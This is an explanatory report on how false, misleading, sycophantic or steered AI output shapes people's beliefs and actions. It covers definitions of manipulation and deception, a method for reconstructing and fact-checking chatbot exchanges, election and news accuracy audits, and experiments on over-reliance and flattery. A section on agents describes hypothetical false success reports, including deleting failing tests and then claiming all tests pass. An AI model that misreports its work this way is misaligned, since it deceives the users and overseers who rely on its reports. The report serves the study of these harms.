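# Undue influence by AI systems through false or misleading output: tracing the effects on belief and action, and deciding who answers for them

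## What undue influence by AI output means, and the two layers of harm

An AI system exerts undue influence when it affects what a person believes or chooses by illegitimate means, such as concealing something, abusing the person's trust, or acting without their consent. Courts have their own tests for undue influence, but the problem extends beyond the law. Most of these systems are chatbots and assistants that run on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text how to produce a fluent reply to almost any question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, estimates that hundreds of millions of people interact with AI-generated content every day. Much of the influence this has on them is harmless or useful, but some of it leaves people with false beliefs, and some of those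 people act on them.

False output is a statement by an AI system that is untrue. Misleading output is broader. It leads a reasonable reader to a false belief, whether through falsehood, omission, selection, unwarranted confidence or flattery, so every sentence in it may be accurate. The cause may be an honest error, sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy) or steering (instructions or training that make a model push users towards a conclusion, usually without their knowledge). Both the developer, which builds the model, and the deployer, which puts it in front of users, can steer it, and the two are often different companies.

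### From output to consequence

In an invented case, a woman with a bad back asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together. The chatbot replies that the combination is safe, which is false. She believes the answer, takes both, and tells her brother, who has the same medicines at home, to do the same.

The case has four links: an output (the reply), a belief (that the pair is safe), an action (she takes the tablets) and a consequence (she falls ill). Her brother has never used the chatbot, so his part starts a new chain, in which her advice takes the place of the chatbot's reply.

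The chain can break at any point. She may read the reply and distrust it, believe it but never buy the second medicine, or take both and come to no harm. Even an unbroken chain does not prove that the reply caused the harm, because she might have taken the tablets anyway. The counterfactual is what a person would have believed or done without the output, and nobody can observe it directly in a single case. Reliance means accepting or acting on a system's output, and over-reliance means doing so when the output is wrong.

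Primary harm occurs in the exchange itself, when the output leaves the person with a false belief or bypasses their reasoning. Secondary harm follows when the person thinks or acts on the output, and it can reach other people. The woman's false belief is primary harm, while her illness and everything that happens to her brother, including his own false belief, are secondary. If she also concludes that the pharmacist who once warned her about the pair was exaggerating, that mistake is secondary too.

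Either layer of harm can be large while the other is small. In this case, the primary harm is only one mistaken belief, which involved no trickery and which the leaflet in the packet would correct, but the secondary harm could be two people in hospital. Suppose instead that over several weeks the chatbot's replies endorse every suspicion she has about her doctor, until she trusts no one else's medical advice. She happens to stay well and need no treatment, so she suffers no physical or financial harm, but the replies have badly damaged her ability to judge what doctors tell her.

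Regulators of medical devices already use a concept close to secondary harm. *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), describes indirect harm as a possible consequence of a medical decision, or of action taken or not taken, based on information from a device. Its examples include misdiagnosis and delayed treatment. The reporting rules cover harm to a patient, a user "or other person", which would include the brother, as well as incidents that might have caused serious harm in less fortunate circumstances. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, takes the same approach to software. The January 2025 version of its *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* lists, among the incidents that may be reportable, an AI chatbot that hallucinates (invents content) and gives a user inaccurate advice.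 Both documents concern medical devices, so they may well not cover a general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets for medical use. Both also count only harm to health, so they do not cover a false belief that could never have hurt anyone.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Primary harm depends partly on how an output influences the person. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) adapts older terms for kinds of influence to language models. It divides influence, its broadest term, into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent physical threat. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist.

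Persuasion can in turn be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. The chatbot's reply is rational persuasion if it quotes the leaflet accurately, manipulation if it uses the woman's fear of pain to hurry her into buying, and deception if a seller has scripted it to hide a known interaction between the drugs. A threat to lock her out of her medical records unless she buys would be coercion.

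Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, kept this scheme and tightened it. They define manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing or depreciating a person's capacity to reason, deception as deliberately causing false beliefs, and coercion as forcibly restricting a person's options. They distinguish these from nudging, which changes how a choice is laid out.

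That adverb changes which cases count. The 2024 definition of manipulative output does not require intent. It covers any output that is likely to convince people, misrepresents information, and is likely to degrade the quality of their decisions. A confident wrong answer about two medicines arguably meets that definition, but it cannot meet the 2026 one, because nobody set out to get around the woman's reasoning. A workable usage is for "persuasion" to mean any influence aimed at changing someone's belief or behaviour, "manipulation" to mean persuasion that gets around or weakens the capacity to reason, and "deception" to mean deliberately causing a false belief. The chatbot's mistake is then misleading output, but not manipulation or deception.

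None of these terms is standardised. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that some writers count force and threats as persuasion, while others limit the term to rational argument. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents that influence one another, treats persuasion, deception and coercion as three separate processes, so it does not count deception as a kind of persuasion. In its definitions, an agent persuades by supplying information, arguments or framings, deceives by supplying false premises, and coerces by making threats and imposing penalties.

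Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its March 2026 revision, sorts most accounts into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and adds that some theorists deny it can be defined. People commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss, which is a problem for the influential view that manipulation is hidden influence. A companion app whose messages plead with a lonely user not to log off would count as manipulative on the pressure account, but might not on the hidden-influence account.

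Real conversations would be hard to classify even with an agreed definition. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. A long exchange with a chatbot can mix the two in the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Two studies that report rates of manipulation may therefore have counted different things, so their definitions need checking before anyone compares the rates.

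### How the labels for harm compare

Primary and secondary harm are closest to process harm and outcome harm, which both Google-led teams use. Process harm comes from how the influence works. Manipulation, for example, fails to respect a person's autonomy, whatever it leads to. Outcome harm comes from the result. Rational persuasion carries no process harm in this scheme but can still cause outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Outcome harm also varies with the person. Advice to track calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is underweight.

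The two pairs of terms are not interchangeable. An honest error that leaves a user with a false belief causes primary harm but no process harm, because it involves no manipulation. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues used the frequency of manipulative cues in the model's messages as a proxy for process harm, and changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. Belief change therefore falls under outcome harm in their division, whereas a false belief is primary harm. They also hold that an attempt at manipulation can harm people regardless of its impact. If the target sees through the attempt and reasons as well as before, there is process harm but no primary harm.

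*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead sets out a framework based on whether harm has happened yet. A harm event is one in which harm definitely occurred. A harm issue is a case where harm did not occur but reasonably could have, and a near-miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent. Harm counts as AI harm only if it would not have occurred without the system's behaviour, though the system need not be the only cause.

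Hoffmann and Frase also separate tangible harm, such as injury, illness or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a false belief, which an observer generally cannot see directly. They note that intangible harm can produce tangible harm, which is the usual route from the primary layer to the secondary one. But when they applied the framework to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, they stopped separating events from issues for intangible harm because the distinction was unclear and the reports had too little detail. It is therefore hardest to tell whether harm has occurred at the primary layer.

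Here is how these labels fall on four versions of the medicines case.

| Version of the case | Primary harm | Secondary harm | Process harm, after Akbulut and colleagues | Label, after Hoffmann and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error; she takes both medicines and falls ill | One false belief | Serious illness | None | Harm event |
| Honest error; a neighbour happens to spot the packets just before she takes them | One false belief, soon corrected | None | None | Near-miss |
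| A seller steers the chatbot to invent a deadline; she buys a dearer brand of the same drug | A false belief and a rushed judgement | A few pounds | Yes | Harm event |
| The same steering; she sees through it and buys nothing | None | None | Yes | Harm issue |

Other vocabularies match the two layers less closely. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) mentions "primary, secondary and tertiary impacts" and notes that they are hard to tell apart, but does not define them. "Secondary" in a harm taxonomy need not mean harm caused through somebody's belief. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which codes 1,901 AI incidents, allows one label per incident for the layer where harm first arose. A wrong output that harmed the person it concerned goes under the system's capability, while over-reliance goes under human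 interaction. The medicines case involves both, so a coder would have to choose one. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* describes another attempt at common terms, built around "AI incidents" and "AI hazards".

### Intent, falsity and harm

Whether an output was false, whether anyone meant it to mislead, and whether it hurt anyone are separate questions. The chatbot's reply about the medicines was false and harmful, but nobody intended it. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can cite a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, which is true but intended to influence. The allergic child is harmed without any falsehood or ill will. A lie that nobody believes is false and intended to mislead, but it may hurt no one. Even for human speakers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* reports no universally accepted definition of lying,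 and it separates what lying is from whether it is wrong. Intent is even harder to identify with AI systems. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to evaluate cases in which people are misled and no identifiable human intention accounts for the influence. Undue influence is a judgement about how the influence worked, so it can't be decided by whether anyone was hurt.

### The order of an assessment

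Someone who has to judge a case, or guard against the next one, can follow the chain from the output to the harm and only then turn to blame and remedy:

1. Establish what the output was, word for word if possible, and how it misled.
2. Find out why the person accepted it.
3. Measure how far the belief moved, compared with the counterfactual.
4. Trace the belief to an action, and the action to a harm.
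5. Estimate how often the same thing happens among other users.
6. Judge whether the influence was undue.
7. Decide who is legally responsible, which may mean the developer, the deployer, the user or several of them.
8. Work out what would have prevented the influence, and what can still correct it.

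## Establishing what the system said and how it misled

The woman in the medicines case may remember the chatbot telling her that the two medicines were safe together, when it wrote that most people can take them together at low doses. The chatbot's exact words and the question she asked determine whether the output was false and whether it misled her.

### Recovering the exchange

The transcript should include every earlier turn of the conversation, because a language model bases each reply on its whole input, not just the last question. Many products add stored details from past chats to that input. An investigator also needs the date, the model version, the system prompt (hidden instructions that the deployer places ahead of the user's messages) and any web pages the system retrieved before replying.

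Each missing part of this record prevents a different finding. A screenshot preserves the output but not the system prompt, so investigators may be unable to tell whether a false statement was a mistake or the result of the seller's instructions. Without the retrieved pages, nobody can tell whether the model invented a claim or copied it from an unreliable website. A link only partly replaces a saved copy, because the page may have changed. Without the model version, investigators may later test a different model with the same product name.

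Asking the chatbot again does not establish what it said the first time. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on US election questions for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, and they warn in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* that the same prompt can produce materially different answers from one run to the next. Answers also change over months. Fortune (2025) describes a study, led by Sarah Cen, that tracked what models associated with the candidates in the 2024 US presidential race. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden in the race, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". A rerun is still useful as circumstantial evidence. The woman's account becomes more believable if the same version gives the false answer in 15 out of 20 tries, and less believable if it never does, though it could still be true.

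The rerun should also use the same product she did. De la Fuente and colleagues queried five of their six models through developer interfaces, which may not have the same system prompts, filters or election safeguards as the consumer apps.

Even with a full record, an investigator can often prove that a reply was false but not explain why the model produced it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) traces invented content to weaknesses in the training data, the training process and the filters meant to catch errors. Prompts and outputs sometimes expose gaps in the data or the filters, but outsiders can see very little of the training process.

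### Ways of misleading, and the evidence for each

A checker can find invention, omission and unwarranted confidence by comparing the reply with good sources, because all three are features of the text. Sycophancy and steering are causes, and establishing them usually takes a further experiment or document. One reply can easily combine several of these five.

An AI system can invent a falsehood or copy one from a source, and the two can look the same to the user. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union compiled from a study of news answers, gives an example of invention in which ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor the policy existed. Innovating for the Public Good's *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (2026) describes a case of copying, in which AI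 answers on 15 US midterm races included figures from a firm called Wedgewood Polls. Major poll aggregators had also used the firm's numbers before it admitted on October 20, 2026 that it had been fabricating its data.

Opening the cited page separates the two, and it also shows whether outdated information came from the source. Copilot told a Canadian evaluator that NATO had 30 members, as its 2023 source said, although Sweden had joined since. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, even though the source it cited had the right answer.

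A true statement can mislead because of its context or what it leaves out. According to another answer in the toolkit, climate change intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024. A reader would take that as 11%, but the source explained that only 29 of the events had enough data to judge, which makes the proportion 86%. To catch this, the checker has to read the source for what the reply left out. Şimşek (2026), in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*, points out that AI systems influence access to news by selecting, ranking, summarising and framing it, often while obscuring where it came from. This makes it harder for users to notice an omission themselves.

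An answer overstates confidence when its wording is firmer than the evidence supports. Czech law neither permits nor prohibits surrogacy, but Perplexity described it as banned. Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it. An overconfident claim may still turn out to be true, so the test is whether a careful person with the same sources on the same day would have stated it as firmly.

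To test for sycophancy, the investigator has to vary the user's stated opinion and hold everything else constant, because a chatbot may agree with a user who is right. Suppose the chatbot calls the two medicines safe when the woman writes that her sister takes both, and unsafe when she writes that her pharmacist objects. If this happens across repeated runs, the opinion she signals is changing the answer. De la Fuente and colleagues asked their six models leading questions about election controversies. In English, the models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of answers and affirmed it in about 1%. These were single questions, mostly about controversies that journalists had already covered heavily, and the researchers caution that longer conversations could produce more sycophancy.

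The search for evidence of steering starts with the system prompt. If it contains an instruction to favour one brand, the investigator can run the same model without that line and see what changes. Output that favours the deployer's interests is a reason to investigate, but training data could produce the same bias by accident. A system prompt with no such instruction doesn't rule out steering by the deployer, because a company can also steer a model through training. In that case, the evidence is in its training records and internal messages. Harmful instructions don't always have a bad motive, and Shao notes that well-intentioned guardrails can produce falsehoods.

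### False reports by agents about their own work

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as editing files or placing orders, and then reports what it did. Suppose the woman asks an agent to cancel her repeat order for the second medicine. The agent replies that it has done so, but the parcel arrives anyway. The evidence of whether that reply was false is in the log of the agent's actions and the pharmacy's records, not in a reference book.

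If the log contains no cancellation request, the agent reported work that it never attempted. If it contains a request followed by an error message, the agent reported a failure as a success. If it contains a confirmation from the pharmacy, which then shipped the parcel anyway, the agent accurately passed on the pharmacy's false statement. The log has to come from the software that executed the actions, because the agent's own summary is in doubt.

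An agent's report can also be accurate but misleading. Suppose a programmer asks for a bug fix, and the agent deletes the five tests that failed, then reports that all tests pass. To catch this, the checker needs to compare what the user asked for, what actually changed, and what the report mentioned. Audits of chatbots' answers to questions do not measure how often this happens, so their error rates do not cover agents.

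### Checking the claims

For ordinary answers, the checker first splits the text into claims that could each be true or false independently. Each claim has to keep its qualifiers, since "safe" and "safe at low doses" are different claims. The checker leaves out opinions and advice but keeps the factual claims they presuppose. For example, "Just take both tonight" presupposes that the combination is safe.

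The next step is to write out the correct answer, preferably before reading the model's, so that a fluent reply does not influence it. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote full answers to all their ordinary voting questions in advance, using official state and local sources supplemented by reporting on recent lawsuits and legislation. The answer must be correct for the date of the exchange. Five of the six models answered that Arizona voters had five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature. That had been the law, but a temporary rule covering the 2026 election allowed five calendar days.

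The checker then rates each claim, preferably judging separately whether it is true and whether the cited source supports it. A true claim with an irrelevant citation is a sourcing failure, though it leaves the reader with a true belief. For some claims, no good source will confirm or contradict them, and counting these as false inflates the error rate.

Someone also has to decide how wrong an answer must be to count as false. Meta's model, Muse Spark, twice gave election day as November 4 when it was November 3. An error of one day would hardly matter in a history essay, but here it could make someone miss the chance to vote. A rater who scores accuracy from 0 to 100 likewise has to choose the score below which an answer counts as false. The safest approach is to set the threshold before seeing the results and to report how much the rate of false answers changes under a stricter or looser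 one.

Large audits often use a language model as the rater, and its ratings then need to be checked against human ones. Overall agreement is a weak test because most claims are true. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a rater that passes every claim agrees with a perfect human checker 95% of the time but catches no false claims. A better rater that catches 40 of the 50 but wrongly flags 38 of the 950 true claims has only slightly higher agreement, at 95.2%. It would also report an error rate of 7.8% instead of the real 5%, and nearly half of its flags would be wrong. The useful figures are therefore the share of false claims that the rater catches and the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The sample that people check has to include enough false claims to measure both.

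For the ordinary voting questions, De la Fuente and colleagues used a language model to pick out possible problems. Seven analysts then coded the answers by hand, and analysts independently reviewed a sample of 300. For the leading questions, a language model did the coding, and analysts who reviewed a 5% sample put its accuracy at between 92% and 100%. That sample would have been about 30 of the 600 answers. Only 11 of the 600 affirmed a false claim, so the sample may well have included none of them, and we can't learn much from it about whether the model would have missed such answers.

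### What claim-checking misses

Checking an answer sentence by sentence cannot catch an omission, because no sentence contains it. It can also miss misleading framing. When Proof News tested chatbots in early 2024 for *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Claude described allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 as "a complex political issue". That description is hard to call false, but it omits that several official reviews had upheld the result.

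Investigators can catch misleading omissions by listing in advance what a complete answer must contain. Utah's postal ballots ask for four identification digits, but in 2026 the state still counts a ballot without them if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions on postal voting, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained that a matching signature was enough. The other five could have passed a claim-by-claim check and still left a voter afraid that a blank field would void the ballot.

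An invented example shows how much an omission can change a verdict. A woman in an imaginary state tells a chatbot that this is her first election and asks how to vote by post. The chatbot's answer contains ten claims.

| Claim | Rating |
|---|---|
| 1. Any registered voter can vote by post | True |
| 2. Voters must apply for a ballot | True |
| 3. Applications close 11 days before election day | True |
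| 4. Voters can apply online | True |
| 5. A witness must sign the envelope | True |
| 6. The witness must be a registered voter | Outdated: any adult citizen can now sign |
| 7. The envelope needs no stamp | True |
| 8. The ballot must arrive by 8 p.m. on election day | True |
| 9. Voters can track their ballots online | True |
| 10. The state opened postal voting to everyone in 1998 | False: it was 2002 |

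Eight of the ten claims are true, so the answer scores 80%. It fails under a rule that allows no false or outdated claims. It passes under a rule that asks whether someone who follows the answer could lose their vote, because the year is irrelevant and a registered voter is still a valid witness. (A strict judge might object that claim 6 could defeat someone who knows no registered voters.)

The state also requires first-time voters to enclose a copy of their identification, which the answer does not mention. The woman follows all ten claims, and the county rejects her ballot. The answer still scores 80%, or 73% if the checker adds the missing requirement as an eleventh, failed item, but under the lost-vote rule the verdict changes from pass to fail. The same text would have been adequate for someone who had voted before. If she had not mentioned that this was her first election, the checker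 would have to decide whether a careful answer should still cover first-time voters, and reasonable checkers could disagree.

### Error rates in deployed assistants

Published audits report different results in large part because they use different rules. The largest recent audit covers the 2026 US midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises research that Dewey Digital carried out for Innovating for the Public Good on seven platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers on 63 close races by late October. The accuracy figures for voting logistics come from an October sample rather than the full collection.

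In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published a study with the BBC in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated answers about news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They counted an issue as significant if it could materially mislead the user. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

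| Source | Answers scored | Narrower rule | Broader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 900 English answers on voting, June 2026 | 12% inaccurate or outdated | 29% when incomplete answers count too |
| Gardner | Sample on voting logistics, October 2026 | 5.9% could mislead a voter | 13.9% wrong or outdated on a stated fact |
| EBU | More than 3,000 news answers, mid-2025 | 20% with major accuracy issues | 45% with any significant issue |
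| Bloomberg Government | Election answers in Forum AI's test, published May 2026 | Nearly 36% with a factual error | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources |

Headline figures of 90% and 5.9% could both be correct, since they measure different things. Under Forum AI's broad rule, an answer can fail for a poor choice of sources even if every fact in it is right. Sourcing also accounts for much of the EBU's 45%, with serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives Gemini's rate as 76%, mainly because of poor sourcing, so that figure is a bad guide to how often Gemini got the news itself wrong. The 20% figure is a better starting point for studying false beliefs about the news. The models tested are now more than a year old, but no later round seems to have replaced the study, and Advanced Television's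 *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still giving its figures in July 2026.

Averages also hide large differences between products. In Gardner's October figures for voting logistics, about a third of Claude's answers contained wrong or outdated facts, against a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Muse Spark. They chose ten states because they had recent rule changes, litigation or past controversies, so the results probably overstate the problem nationwide.

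Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Claude's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources, but an answer can link to the right website and still contain the wrong deadline. Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026) describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots using addresses in every US county. The chatbots made significant errors, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had set up partnerships to supply election information. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The errors often came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written.

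Answer quality also varies with the language of the question. In the June test, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish answers, mostly because the Spanish answers left more out. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An investigator who reruns a Spanish speaker's question in English may therefore get a better answer than the speaker did.

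## Finding why the person accepted it

After establishing that the chatbot called the two medicines safe, the investigator needs to find out why the woman believed it, when she could have ignored the reply, read the leaflet or rung the pharmacist. Researchers have tested several explanations, and more than one may apply to the same person.

### A ready answer in place of "I don't know"

Someone who doesn't know whether two medicines can be taken together can leave the question open until she has asked an expert. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether an available AI answer makes people less willing to leave a question open. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance for four.

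Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and they could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent them. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost without exception. (Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 were often right, although every model they tried failed on the hardest question.)

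In the first experiment, some participants could ask the live model each question. The tool failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers and used those answers in the later experiments too. The last three experiments added a payment rule under which some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to every question.

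| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live model | No | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b, stored answers | No | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, reminder of the stakes at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
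| 3, reminder of the stakes at each question | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unsolicited advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, unsolicited advice | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every version. It also made people much more confident. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, the average rating without money at stake was 29.6 out of 100 for participants without the AI and 75.9 for those with it. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

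Participants with the AI's advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted the model's wrong answer in place of a correct one they already had or could have reached.

Money helped only partly. In experiment 3, it reduced how often participants consulted the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 times out of six, and raised their accuracy and willingness to decline. Participants with the AI still declined far less often than those without it. At the average results from experiment 2, the payment rule would cost a participant with the AI about 38 cents over six questions, compared with 8 cents for one without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

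The results for unsolicited advice matter because many people now see AI answers at the top of their search results. Someone who has never opened a chatbot could be affected in the same way. The experiments don't establish the cause. People may trust the AI, it may feel easier to commit to an answer once one is on the screen, or a fluent sentence may suppress the doubt that would otherwise make them pause.

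### Following a wrong answer through a reasoning problem

A person can catch an error in a logic puzzle by reasoning alone, which isn't possible with the colour of a cartoon turtle. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people do catch such errors in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Their three preregistered experiments gave 1,372 participants seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten is the answer that comes to mind.

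In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its instructions called for the right answer and 31.5% when they called for the wrong one. The chatbot group's percentages include puzzles on which the participant never opened the chat. Confidence averaged 77.0 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it, and it did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

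Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a task but keeps judging the result. But they infer surrender from the answer a participant submits, so their measure also counts someone who thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, even though that person doesn't fit the definition.

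The paper gives two rates for following wrong advice, and both are easy to misread. They are shares of puzzles, not of people, and they count only puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong and the participant consulted it. In the first experiment, the rate was 79.8%. Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it would be wrong, so they followed the wrong advice on about 42% of all such puzzles. Across the three experiments, the rate was 73.2%. Participants rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle another 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

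A 30-second time limit made people less accurate in general but barely changed how often they followed wrong advice. But when participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right, they rejected wrong advice on 42.3% of the puzzles where they consulted the AI, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

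In the combined data, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had roughly four times the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it. The odds were about half as high for those who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of effortful thinking, and nearly two-thirds lower for those who scored that much higher on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). These are correlations, so they don't prove that lowering someone's trust would protect them. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and its errors made no significant difference to their scores. They trusted AI less than the regular users did, but they were no more intelligent.

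### Detail and tone

The wording of a reply also affects how much people believe it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people in the United States to judge 24 statements, half factual and half matters of opinion. Participants rated their belief in each statement from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and rated it again. The low-detail responses contained one citation and one key fact, while the high-detail ones contained at least two citations, two key facts and two statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("Undoubtedly").

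Extra detail multiplied the odds that a participant would change sides by about 2.4. Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after a response in a hedged tone, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Only the neutral tone made people significantly more likely to change sides than the hedged tone did, although Wu and colleagues had expected the emphatic tone to work best.

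The neutral style was also the model's default. An investigator who searches the transcript for words like "definitely" may therefore miss the most persuasive style, a flat statement with a source attached. The detailed responses also contained more claims, and the number of claims may itself persuade people.

All the AI's answers to the factual questions were correct, so the participants who moved towards them usually ended up better informed. We can plausibly infer that false answers benefit equally from detail and a neutral tone, since a model can attach figures and citations to an invented claim as easily as to a true one. Prior belief also mattered, as people who started out unsure moved much further. This fits the case of a woman who asked about the medicines because she did not know.

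Participants also misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of cases, so it's worth checking that someone understood a reply before explaining why they accepted it.

### Agreement and flattery

A reply that agrees with the user gives her little reason to examine it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this with quarrels between people, where there is often no fact to look up. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, each describing a conflict in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

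They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of chat. Participants who got the agreeable replies in that live chat rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined conflicts were larger, with increases of 62% and 43% in feeling right.

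Participants also rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it was only echoing their own view, and in one experiment the effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. People trusted the same text less when researchers labelled it as coming from an AI instead of a human, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

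Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Every participant received either endorsement or disapproval, because readers tended to take replies meant to be neutral as mild approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproving replies making people more self-critical, and the experiments cannot show how much flattery affects people compared with asking nobody.

### Belief offloading, a hypothesis

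These experiments measured people's answers during or soon after a single session. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, offer a theory of what may happen over a longer period, without data to test it. They propose that people can hand over to an AI system the work of forming and maintaining beliefs, much as they hand over phone numbers to their phones. Their theory sets three conditions:

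1. *Uptake.* The person adopts the belief because of the AI's output, which must do more than remind her of something she already thought.
2. *Formation.* She reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. *Integration.* The belief lasts, and it guides her in other situations.

In an example from Guingrich and colleagues, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. She keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with a "posh" group, although her own values might have led her to the cheaper Aldi. Guingrich and colleagues expect such a belief to change related ones, and they hold that a person can meet the first condition while feeling that she made up her own mind.

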